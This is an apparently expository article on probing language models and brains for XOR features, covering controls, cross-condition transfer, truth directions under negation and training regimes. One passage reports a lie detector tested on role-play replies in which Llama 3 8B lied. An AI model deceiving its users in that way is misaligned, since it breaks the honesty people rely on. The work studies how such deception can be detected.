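plus a constant, where u, v and w are directions and w carries the product term. If a is balanced within each group, subtracting the group means leaves

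(a − ½)u for plain statements and (a − ½)(u + w) for negated ones.

To decode XOR, the probe needs a direction along which u has a positive component and u + w a negative one. Such a direction exists unless u + w is zero or points the same way as u. Without a product term, w is zero and the two groups coincide, so each remaining activation pattern occurs equally often with XOR values of 0 and 1, and no probe of any kind can do better than 50%. Subtracting the means therefore lowers the baseline from 75% to 50% without removing the evidence for a product term.

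### Controls and failed replications

Any large nonlinear network might make XORs readable by chance. Marks tested this by shuffling the entries within each of the model's weight arrays, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because each word still has the same embedding (its initial list of numbers) wherever it appears. The XOR probe no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. Training therefore makes XORs more readable than the architecture and the spread of the weights do alone.

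This doesn't contradict the theorem by Hänni and colleagues about random layers, which assumes that few features are active at once and doesn't guarantee that a trained probe will find the readout.

An experiment by Fabien Roger suggests that redundancy in the input also matters. Roger passed lists of random values, each 1 or −1, through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections. A probe could find the XOR of two values when the list consisted of many copies of a shorter list, but not when every entry was independent. With copies, each neuron responds to fewer independent features, and each feature has more influence on whether the neuron switches on, which makes the product terms larger. Roger thought features in language models are often redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough to explain Marks's result.

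Others decoded XOR less accurately than Marks did, using different models. One commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each of 100,000 product reviews and probed an unnamed internal model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the two parts were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. The commenter had low confidence in the result. If sentiment was only 90% decodable, the baseline was about 70%, so even 75% accuracy might reflect a weak product term. Another commenter had tested Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, and found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

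Readers also objected that some probes in the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which shouldn't happen with independent test data. The likely cause was splitting a small, balanced dataset into training and test sets. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If all five true ones are among the eight training examples, both test examples are false, and a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. Marks accepted this and reran the test on 10,000 inputs made from random text, where the very low scores disappeared. In the rerun, probes also did poorly at distinguishing "true" from "false", which Marks attributed to recording the activations one token later. This limits what the control can show, because a probe can't be expected to find an XOR in a layer where one of its parts is hard to read.

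Direct replications on newer models are hard to find, and work from 2026 mostly addresses related questions. Lee and Kondor gave Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters prompts that declared three statements true or false. They trained a linear probe for each statement, then tried to compute logical combinations of the statements from the three probe scores. At every layer they tested, XOR required products of two scores and three-way parity required products of three. For parity, weighted sums of the scores had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48, adding pairwise products raised it to at most 0.68, and adding the three-way product raised it to at least 0.999. But this procedure uses only the three scores and discards everything else in the activations, including any product terms the model had computed. The results therefore confirm a mathematical property of XOR but don't show whether Pythia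 encodes XOR.

### Why a model might encode XORs it doesn't need

Participants in the discussion offered three main explanations. The first is interference between features that share components, such as features in superposition, which share neurons. Attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) could have the same effect, because each has a limited amount of attention to distribute. A head will carry less of a when it also carries b. In the notation above, the direction for a shifts from u to u + w. A probe can detect even a small shift if it is systematic.

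If this is right, XORs should be common but weak, with little separation between the two classes, and they should appear even when XOR doesn't help with the network's task. The commenter who proposed this suggested testing it on a network built by hand to compute several features in superposition, but no XORs. Newgas's toy network comes close, but its task was to compute ANDs, which supply product terms directly.

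Marks gave most weight to a second explanation, in which the probe adds up many useful features the model has learned. A model might have a feature for the basketball player Michael Jordan, which is the AND of a first name and a surname and therefore contains their product term. No such feature exists for "Alice" and "not", but many learned features could each correlate slightly with some combination of the two. This explanation accounts for the shuffled network's result, since that network has no learned features to add up. It also predicts that XOR directions will have low salience. Marks was not fully convinced, because nearly perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise.

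The third explanation is that models compute XORs because XORs are useful. A model that has to interpret negation may well combine "not" with many other features, even though most of the combinations don't matter. If so, XORs involving "not" should be stronger than XORs of two arbitrary words such as "true" and "banana". One commenter added that training a model to be sparse, or to very low loss, should remove the XORs without a clear use. Shah expected usefulness to explain some XORs and accidents of computation to explain the rest. Another participant predicted that models would compute XORs of only the most salient features, which would keep the total number manageable.

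Three-way XORs could help separate these accounts. Shah expected accidental XORs to fade quickly as more features are involved. For example, if the presence of b changes the direction for a by a tenth, and the presence of c changes that shift by a tenth, the three-way term is only a hundredth the size of the original direction. On the usefulness account, three-way XORs should be rare because later layers seldom need them. Marks replied that the two-way XORs looked useless as well. A model that computes useless XORs of pairs but not XORs of XORs would need some way to treat basic features differently from XORs. Shah thought larger weights for the basic features would be enough.

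A test of three-way XORs needs a baseline higher than 75%. If a layer supplies a, b, c and all their pairwise products, a linear readout can get seven of the eight input combinations right. A probe's accuracy on a three-way XOR is therefore evidence of a three-way product only if it exceeds 87.5%.

### Stronger probes and control tasks

A nonlinear probe can compute the product term itself. Lee and Kondor used a random linear map to encode two binary values in 64 dimensions. A linear probe for whether the values were equal scored 50.1%, while a probe that could multiply activations scored 100%. The encoding contained no product term, so the nonlinear probe must have combined the values itself.

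Their experiment on grammar shows the same thing with a real language model. A subject and a verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the negation of an XOR. Lee and Kondor took subjects and verbs from different sentences, which the model had processed separately, so the model could not have computed whether they agreed. A probe that multiplied two weighted sums of features still detected agreement with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Lee and Kondor propose such probes as monitoring tools, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the multiplication. The main reason to keep probes for XOR linear is that this does matter for finding out what a network computes.

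Probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced control tasks to measure this. For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

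Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, were not selective. Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but much more selective on the second, so which layer seems to represent grammar better depends on the measure. They also found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks, and were more selective. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports the same advantage for linear probes on word identity and inflection in more recent language models.

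The random labels have to be assigned according to whatever shortcut the probe might be using. For XOR, assigning a random label to each of the four combinations of a and b would be a poor control, because a linear probe can learn most such assignments. Assigning a random label to each city would show whether the probe recognises cities. Similarly, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences as its control for parity. The control probes score between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes score at least 99.97%.

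A probe can also use position in the text as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

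*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of function vectors, shows what can happen without a control. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activations with and without worked examples of a task, and adding it to the activations can make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested whether the answers were already present in the activations before the vector was added. The study used six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its tasks included naming the colour of an object. Nadaf trained an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units and counted it as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. The test objects did not appear in the training data.

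On the colour task, the probe was correct for 82% to 88% of inputs in all six models, but a control probe of the same kind scored 88% to 99% after Nadaf had shuffled the answers among the objects. The real probe's accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the models encode the colours. There are few common colours, so a probe can get about 88% by listing the most frequent ones and ignoring the object. Keeping the test objects separate didn't prevent this, because the shortcut doesn't involve remembering objects. Nadaf required the real probe to beat the control by at least 5 percentage points, and none of the six results met this requirement. On a task that asked for the first letter of a word, by contrast, the probe scored 91% on one version of Google's Gemma 2 model and the control only 35%.

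*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. To learn a label for each word, a probe has to recognise the word, and it gets that information from the activations. The paper's prompt-based probing method scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, so its selectivity was low, although other tests in the paper indicated that it was the most selective method. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to run further controls, but it doesn't prove that the activations lack the property.

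### What a positive or negative result supports

A linear probe that clearly beats 75% for XOR on balanced, properly separated data is good evidence that the activations contain a product term or its equivalent. If the result disappears when the weights are shuffled, training helped to put it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes a little further and describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is reasonable whether the feature is incidental or dedicated, since both kinds are in the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses the feature. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues could often remove the features behind a probe's score without changing the model's next word.

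A negative result supports a weaker conclusion, even when a and b are easy to decode. It means that this probe, with this much data, found no usable product term at one layer and one token. The network may compute XOR later or at another token, or may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, as evidence that not all features are linear.

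The researcher may also have chosen the wrong feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece had high error rates, while MLP probes had an error rate of only 1.7%. Linear probes succeeded when researchers instead trained them to predict whether the piece belonged to the player to move. For an occupied square, "black" is the XOR of "belongs to the player to move" and "it is White's turn". The first linear probes had therefore been trained to predict the XOR of a linearly decodable feature and whose turn it was. If the network also encoded whose turn it was linearly, which seems likely, this is a counterexample to the strong claim that networks linearly encode the XOR of any two features.

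## Training a decoder under one condition and testing it under another

A linear probe can find a XOR b in a layer even when the product term is weak. A stricter test checks whether the same readout still works when another property of the input changes. The researcher trains a decoder for a or for a XOR b only on inputs where b is 0, then tests it on inputs where b is 1. Unlike ordinary test data, these inputs come from a condition absent from the training data. The decoder's accuracy on them is called its cross-condition generalisation.

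Two small networks from the first section give different results on this test. For the inputs (a, b) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the two-unit XOR network has hidden activations (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). A probe for XOR trained on all four is always right. With training data only from cases where b is 0, the probe is fitted to just (0,0) and (1,0), so it puts all its weight on the first unit and its threshold at 0.5. Where b is 1, it then outputs 1 for both inputs and is right half the time. In the stepwise parity network, which passes on x = a XOR b, the same procedure produces a probe that depends on x and stays correct when b changes.

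The failed probe would have been the same if it had been trained to decode a, because a and a XOR b are identical when b is 0. It also gets half the answers right as a decoder for a on the new inputs, but only because b pushes both scores past the threshold. The higher score still belongs to a = 1. AUROC ignores the threshold, so it is 1 for a and 0 for a XOR b.

### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists developed this test while studying neurons that respond to mixtures of properties. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) described such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. A neuron's mixed selectivity is linear if its response is a weighted sum of, say, shape and colour, and nonlinear if its response to shape depends on colour. In the nonlinear case, its activity contains a product term. The more product terms a population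 of neurons has, the more functions a linear readout can compute from it.

Shattering dimensionality measures that flexibility as the average accuracy of linear decoders trained on every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions can be split in three ways (by a, by b and by a XOR b), and eight can be split in 35. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) combined this measure with cross-condition generalisation, averaged over all the ways of choosing training and test conditions. It treats the average activity in each condition as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. When four points form a square, decoders for a and b transfer perfectly, but no linear decoder can read XOR. When the points lie at random positions in a space of many neurons, all three groupings are decodable, but none of the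 decoders transfers. Adding the product term bends the square out of its plane, which makes XOR decodable, and a and b still transfer if the bend is moderate.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas while two monkeys responded to four images by holding or releasing a button. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards for all four images changed without warning, so the monkeys had to infer which of two contexts they were in. Decoders read the context with about 90% accuracy both from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the second after an image appeared and from the anterior cingulate cortex just before it appeared. When the decoders were tested on conditions left out of training, accuracy fell to chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but only to about 80% in the anterior cingulate cortex.

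The link to behaviour is less clear. When the monkeys made mistakes, transfer accuracy for context fell by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and by about 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but its estimates were about three times as noisy. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures because only the falls in transfer were significant. The data show that transfer is related to errors, but they don't rule out that ordinary decoding is too.

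They also trained an artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. A linear decoder could read all 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four from the last hidden layer, with a shattering dimensionality of 0.96. Only the two trained splits transferred better than randomly placed points would. The XOR of those two, which groups 1, 3, 6 and 8 together, was decodable but not required by the task, and the transfer test correctly distinguished it from the trained splits.

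A high shattering dimensionality is weak evidence that anything reads the product terms, because they can also serve to protect against noise. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) compare neurons that each respond to one value of one feature with neurons that each respond to a combination. With two features and the same total squared activity, the combination code doubles the squared distance between the most similar stimuli, so noise is less likely to cause one stimulus to be mistaken for another. They also report mixed selectivity in brain data where it makes no behaviourally useful function easier to decode.

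### How much salience a decoder needs

A short calculation shows when a decoder should transfer. Code a and b as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so that the product ab is −1 exactly when a XOR b is true. Suppose the activations are

x = s·a·u + s·b·v + t·ab·w,

where u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1. Then s is the salience of a and of b, and t is the salience of their product. On training inputs with b = −1,

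x = a(su − tw) − sv.

Only the first part depends on a, so the probe that separates the two values of a by the widest margin has the weight vector su − tw. Its score on any input is

(su − tw)·x = a(s² − t²b).

The margin is therefore s² + t² at b = −1, where the probe was trained, and s² − t² at b = +1. The ratio of the second margin to the first is (s² − t²)/(s² + t²). If the saliences are equal, the margin at b = +1 is zero and the probe's accuracy is at chance. If s = 2t, the ratio is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 3/5, so every answer is still right, but with a smaller margin. If t is larger than s, the margin at b = +1 is negative and every answer is wrong.

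The same algebra applies to a decoder for XOR. At b = −1, it has the same training labels as a decoder for a, so it is the same probe. At b = +1, the two labels are opposites, so the XOR decoder's margin is t² − s², and it transfers only if t exceeds s. An XOR feature that is stronger than its parts therefore passes this test, while a weak by-product fails it even if an ordinary probe can read it accurately.

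Noise makes the change gradual. The table assumes equal Gaussian noise in every direction and a probe that is 97.5% accurate in the condition it was trained on.

| Saliences | Share of margin kept by a | Transfer accuracy for a | Transfer accuracy for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3t | 0.8 | 94% | 6% |
| s = 2t | 0.6 | 88% | 12% |
| s = t | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| t = 2s | −0.6 | 12% | 88% |

The share of the margin is also the cosine of the angle between the best directions for reading a at the two values of b. Bernardi and colleagues measure how parallel these directions are with a "parallelism score", and the calculation shows why a high score usually predicts good transfer.

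If a and b differ in salience, the result depends on which one the researcher holds fixed, so it is worth running the test both ways. An XOR decoder trained at one value of b and tested at the other faces interference from the signal for a, whereas holding a fixed during training makes b the source of interference.

### The argument between Marks and Shah

Marks doubted claims about arbitrary XORs partly because of how probes transfer. If b is constant in the training data, a probe for a also picks up a XOR b, which predicts a incorrectly when b changes. If a and a XOR b are equally salient, the probe's accuracy then falls to chance, whereas real probes often keep working. Marks accepted that the problem would be smaller if XORs were less salient than basic features, but thought some of it would remain.

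Shah suggested two ways in which salience could protect a probe. If a is twice as salient as the XOR, training might give the XOR almost no weight. Or the probe might give the XOR noticeable weight and still be right every time, with slightly less confidence, because a outweighs it. Shah doubted the first, and the calculation rules it out for a widest-margin probe, whose weight on the XOR is half its weight on a when s = 2t. The second is correct, but the probe loses two fifths of its margin, which is more than a slight loss of confidence. Probes can therefore work even when XORs are widespread.

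The probe loses more margin when more features change at once. Suppose n features are constant in training and all change in the test data, and the product of each with a has salience t. The remaining margin is s² − nt². If s = 2t, four such changes reduce the margin to zero, and the probe performs at chance. This would fit Marks's observation that transfer gets steadily worse as the test data move further from the training data.

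Whether saliences in real networks differ enough to explain the good transfer is an empirical question. In Marks's principal components, the XOR ranks below "not" and "Alice", as expected. One commenter thought the difference in variation looked too small, but allowed that the plots might be misleading.

The two also disagreed about whether this was a new kind of failure. Shah considered it an ordinary spurious correlation, since a and the XOR are perfectly correlated when b is constant. Marks agreed with that description but thought the problem was much harder to fix. Including both values of b in the training data removes the correlation, but nobody can do this for every feature a model encodes.

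### Truth and negation

In Marks's own results, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did poorly on negated ones. In the calculation, this corresponds to a weak product between truth and the speaker and a strong one between truth and "not".

The strong product, the XOR of truth and negation, represents whether the city and the country match. A sentence's truth is the XOR of that match and the presence of "not", so taking the XOR with negation again recovers the match. A model has to compute the match before it can determine whether the sentence is true.

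Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already found that a truth classifier trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that training on statements about cities and their negations improved transfer, mostly to negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The calculation predicts such an improvement, because the product term no longer correlates with truth when the training data include both kinds of statement.

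Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, separated the two directions explicitly. They coded truth τ and polarity p as 1 or −1, with p = 1 for plain statements, and fitted the activations as

average for the dataset + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The direction t_P multiplies a product term, so it reverses under negation. On topics held out from fitting, t_G classified both kinds of statement accurately, while t_P was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of the two directions, as the probe in the calculation learns su − tw.

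Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from t_G and a separate direction for polarity, which adjusts the threshold. On new topics it was 94% accurate, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same balanced statements. It did better than logistic regression on text less like the training data. On role-play replies in which Llama 3 8B had either lied or told the truth, the detector was 95% accurate and logistic regression 79%, though there were only 104 replies.

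They examined only layer 12. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found that the balance between the two directions shifts with depth. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Variation is proportional to squared salience, so the calculation gives a margin share of roughly (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12. Probes trained on plain statements should therefore invert on negated ones in early layers, fail around layer 12 and transfer in later layers. Poulis and colleagues did find inversion in layers 4 to 10, where these probes had an AUROC near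 0 on negated statements, and good transfer in the middle layers.

They interpret the early direction as mainly capturing polarity, a surface feature. But it can't be polarity alone, because the direction separates true from false plain statements, which have the same polarity. It is better described as encoding whether the city and country match. On this reading, truth changes from a faint feature to a dominant one as the model processes the sentence. A researcher using the transfer test would classify truth as incidental at layer 7 and as dominant ten layers later.

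The result also varies between models. Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), suspected that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. They compared Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, among others, and found more consistent truth directions in the more capable ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low threshold because a probe could pass it even if the general truth direction were only slightly more salient than the one that flips under negation.

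A probe that transfers across negation may still fail to transfer to harder questions. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about exactly how many of two cities are in a given country, which a model can check by looking at each city in turn. The probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, but a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present in a direction the first probe had not learned.

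### Useful features that fail

The test measures how prominent a feature is, but a network can also use features that aren't prominent. A later layer can put a large weight on a small product term, so the XOR may determine the output even when t is well below s. A decoder trained in one condition would still follow a instead, and so get the XOR wrong in the other.

In a combination code, which is an extreme case, one neuron responds to each of the four combinations of a and b, so a, b and their product are equally salient. No decoder transfers, but a downstream neuron can read XOR perfectly by adding the responses of two of the four neurons. Brains may well use codes of this kind. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice to remember whether a wall was black or white and then turn towards the matching arm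 of a virtual maze. The correct turn is an XOR of the remembered colour and the arrangement of the arms. Neurons that mixed the two emerged with learning, and they formed an efficient code before correct choices but not before incorrect ones. This is evidence of a useful product term, whether or not any decoder transfers.

Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, analysed a task in which a picture tells a monkey either to look at the same target as on the previous trial or to switch. The correct response is the XOR of the previous response and the instruction to switch. In both monkeys, a decoder for the current response began to transfer slightly after the response became decodable. A decoder for the rule (stay or switch) transferred in one monkey while the picture was on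 the screen. In the other monkey, the rule was decodable during that time, but the decoder transferred at chance until the picture had gone, even though the two monkeys were equally accurate.

In the second monkey, the rule failed to transfer in one period of the trial but did transfer later, so the failure doesn't show that the rule was irrelevant to the monkey. Fascianelli and colleagues propose that this monkey relied more on the individual pictures, and differences in reaction times support their proposal. If they are right, the failure reflects a real difference in strategy.

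Preprocessing can also make transfer fail. Some researchers rescale activations to have equal variance in every direction. In the calculation, this makes s equal to t and eliminates transfer, even though the rescaled activations contain the same information.

Averaging can also hide a result. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a decoder to tell whether a person was on the left or right of a screen, then tested it on the position of the prey. It scored 0.73 for the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for the prey they had not. The average is close to chance, but both scores were far from what shuffled labels produced. The score of 0.32 means that the decoder tended to give the opposite side, as in the rows of the table with accuracies well below 50%.

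### Cues that pass

A decoder can also transfer without having found the feature. Marks worried that a probe might use the word "China" as a sign of truth, because so many of the large cities in the dataset are in China. Such a probe would transfer perfectly from Alice to Bob because both speakers' statements would contain the same cue, so the transfer would show only that the probe doesn't depend on the speaker.

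Bürger and colleagues found signs of similar cues in Llama 3 8B. After they removed both truth directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. A probe trained on plain and negated city statements after this removal did not transfer to other topics, so whatever it used was specific to cities. They recommend training on equal numbers of statements from each topic to keep such cues from dominating.

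The same flaw can make an incidental XOR look dominant, so topics need to be balanced across the four combinations of a and b here too. Repeating the test across several unrelated changes, such as new topics, new wording or a new set of stimuli, helps with cues that nobody has thought of. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses a new set of stimuli with monkeys learning an XOR task. Over training, a decoder for context came to transfer between two sets of colours.

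## Following the representation through training

The tests so far examine a network or a brain at one stage of training. Recordings from several stages give evidence about where a feature came from. If training only adjusts a readout of existing features, the hidden activations for a given input should stay nearly the same while performance improves. If training builds a new feature, the activations should reorganise, and the feature should strengthen as performance improves.

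### Two regimes of training

In the kernel (or lazy) regime, training barely changes the internal features and mainly finds weights for them. In the feature-learning (or rich) regime, training changes the features themselves.

A network can be in the kernel regime even if nobody has frozen its hidden layers. As long as every weight stays close to its starting value, the output is approximately

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ (change in weight i) · gᵢ(x),

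where f₀ is the output before training and gᵢ(x) is the rate at which the output changes with weight i. The rates depend on the input but hardly change during training. They therefore act as fixed features, and the changes in the weights act as a linear readout of them. In a ReLU network, the rate for an input weight is proportional to that input when the unit is on and zero when it is off. These features include product terms, so a network in the kernel regime can still learn XOR.

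The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are in these features by multiplying their rates weight by weight and summing the products. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that this kernel stays constant throughout training when the hidden layers are infinitely wide and have the standard normalisation.

A rough calculation shows that each unit has to move less during training in a wider network. Suppose a network has h hidden units with starting weights of about 1, and its output is the sum of their contributions divided by √h and multiplied by a constant α. If training shifts every unit by δ in a helpful direction, the shifts add up and the output changes by about α√h·δ. Each unit therefore has to move by only about 1/(α√h) to change the output by 1. With α = 1, that is a tenth for 100 units and a hundredth for 10,000. *Disentangling feature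 and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that the same quantity, α√h, separates feature learning from lazy training in experiments. In those experiments, halving the error took about four times as many examples with feature learning and about eight times as many with lazy training.

Larger initial weights have a similar effect to greater width. If all the weights of a two-layer network start out twice as large, they need only a quarter of the relative change to produce a given change in the output. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the transition between the kernel and rich regimes exactly for a family of simple linear networks. *Get rich quick* (2024) adds that the relative size of the weights in different layers also matters, and can move a network between the regimes even when all the weights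 are small.

Wide networks don't have to be lazy. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that if training must be stable and useful, the only free choice is how much the hidden activations change. At the lazy end, the proportional change shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, as in the calculation above with α = 1. At the rich end, it doesn't shrink, provided the network's initial outputs are small. Networks of ordinary width can lie anywhere between the two.

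*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) shows how the size of a network's initial weights affects what it learns on an XOR task. The networks received the sine and cosine of two angles and had to compute the XOR of whether each angle lay in the upper half of its circle, which depends only on the sines. Networks with 100 hidden units and small initial weights learned to ignore the cosines, and gave correct answers on a block of angle pairs left out of training. Networks with large initial weights kept their random mixture of all four inputs and failed on that block. The block tested new values of continuous quantities, while the next section covers new pairings of familiar parts.

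### Measuring the movement

The simplest measure is the size of the change in the weights divided by their initial size, but it does not show whether the change had anything to do with the task. Alignment measures address this by comparing the similarity between pairs of inputs, computed from either the tangent kernel or the hidden activations, with the similarity between their labels.

For XOR, we can calculate the alignment of the activations from the saliences in the previous section. If a and b each have salience s, and their product has salience t, the alignment with the XOR label is

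t² / √(2s⁴ + t⁴).

The alignment is 0 without a product term, 0.17 when s = 2t, 0.58 when the saliences are equal, and 0.94 when t = 2s. A rise in alignment during training therefore means the product has become more prominent relative to its parts.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue for another measure, manifold capacity, in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*. The activations for each class form a cloud of points, and manifold capacity measures how few dimensions are enough for a linear readout to separate the clouds. In two-layer networks, capacity distinguished degrees of feature learning better than weight change or alignment did.

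They also trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back in as input at the next time step, on standard neuroscience tasks. Networks whose initial connections had a simple, low-rank structure changed more than networks with high-rank connections because they started with fewer useful features, but both reached about the same capacity. A network that hardly changes during training may therefore have had the feature from the start, which is a particular concern when researchers start from a pretrained model.

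The representation can also keep changing when performance doesn't improve. Chou and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in ten classes and found at least four stages of change in its last layer, although accuracy levelled off early. When feature learning was very strong, a linear probe for a different set of classes became much less accurate, even though the network stayed accurate on its own ten. Features that don't help with the training task may therefore disappear late in training, so a single recording could capture one before it fades.

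### How many examples XOR requires

The two regimes differ sharply when the network has to discover which inputs matter. Suppose each example has 1,000 inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the XOR of two of them, written as −x₁x₂. No single input is correlated with the label. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and random fixed features treat them all alike, so a readout must in effect estimate a coefficient for every pair.

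In the kernel regime, learning this function takes on the order of d² examples. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network needs only about d examples, times a power of log d, when stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. For 1,000 inputs, d² is a thousand times d, but the theorem doesn't specify the power of the logarithm, so it doesn't predict how many fewer examples the network needs at that size.

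Glasgow's proof follows the hidden units through two phases. At first the network's output is close to zero, and the units develop almost independently. If a unit with a positive output weight responds slightly more to (1,−1) than to (−1,1) on the relevant inputs, the examples that activate it include a few more with (1,−1). Both patterns have the label 1, so training strengthens this difference in response. Training weakens a slight difference in favor of (1,1) over (−1,−1), because those examples have the label −1. The useful difference starts at only around 1/√d of the unit's weights but grows exponentially.

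The second phase begins once these preferences dominate the network's output. A unit with a strong preference gets a larger output weight, which makes its input weights grow faster. Such units outgrow the rest, so only a small fraction of the units has to find the relevant inputs.

Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extended the result to Gaussian inputs, where many examples lie very close to the boundary between the classes. About d examples are again enough, up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 600 inputs and 400 units, the units gradually separated into four groups, one for each combination of signs, and the groups grew at similar rates. Flipping 5% of the labels noticeably lowered test performance.

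Other work has reduced the size of the network and the number of training steps. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) needed about d examples, a constant number of units and roughly log d steps. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) reports similar figures. Both use units that square their weighted sum, which makes the problem easier because (x₁ + x₂)² already contains the product x₁x₂, so training only has to find the right pair. Kou and colleagues also show that their method needs about dᵏ⁻¹ examples for parity of k bits. Long parities therefore still require many examples even with feature learning, with four bits already needing about d³.

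A network can also fit its training examples before it learns XOR. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu et al. (2023) trained a network on clusters of points with XOR labels, some of them deliberately wrong. After one step, the network was a linear classifier that fitted the training data perfectly, as a linear probe can when it has more weights than examples, but it did little better than chance on new data. In later steps it learned features that generalised, and its test accuracy became nearly optimal. Training accuracy was perfect both before and after this change, so it did not reveal the change.

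### Feature learning without an XOR feature

In Glasgow's trained network, the hidden layer has changed a great deal, yet no unit computes XOR. Its output is approximately a multiple of

|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|,

which equals −2x₁x₂ when the inputs are 1 or −1. Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLU units, and each of those units responds to one of the four combinations. Training has built the parts specifically for XOR, but the output layer still assembles them. Reorganised activations are therefore evidence against a readout of features that were there from the start, but they don't show that the network has an XOR feature.

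In fact, a single hidden layer that receives only a and b can't represent XOR more strongly than its parts. Code both inputs as 1 or −1, and take a unit with an increasing activation function and positive weights, the larger one on a. Its response rises, or stays level, from (−1,−1) to (−1,1) to (1,−1) to (1,1). If the three rises are r, q and p, the coefficients in its response are

(r + 2q + p)/4 for a, (r + p)/4 for b and (p − r)/4 for ab.

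The coefficient of ab is never larger in magnitude than that of a or b, and negative weights change only the signs. This holds for every unit, so the product is at most as salient as a or b. An XOR decoder transfers only if the product is more salient than the feature that changes, so after one hidden layer the decoder can transfer no better than chance. In Glasgow's units, the product is exactly as salient as a or b, because the units form a combination code like the one in the previous section.

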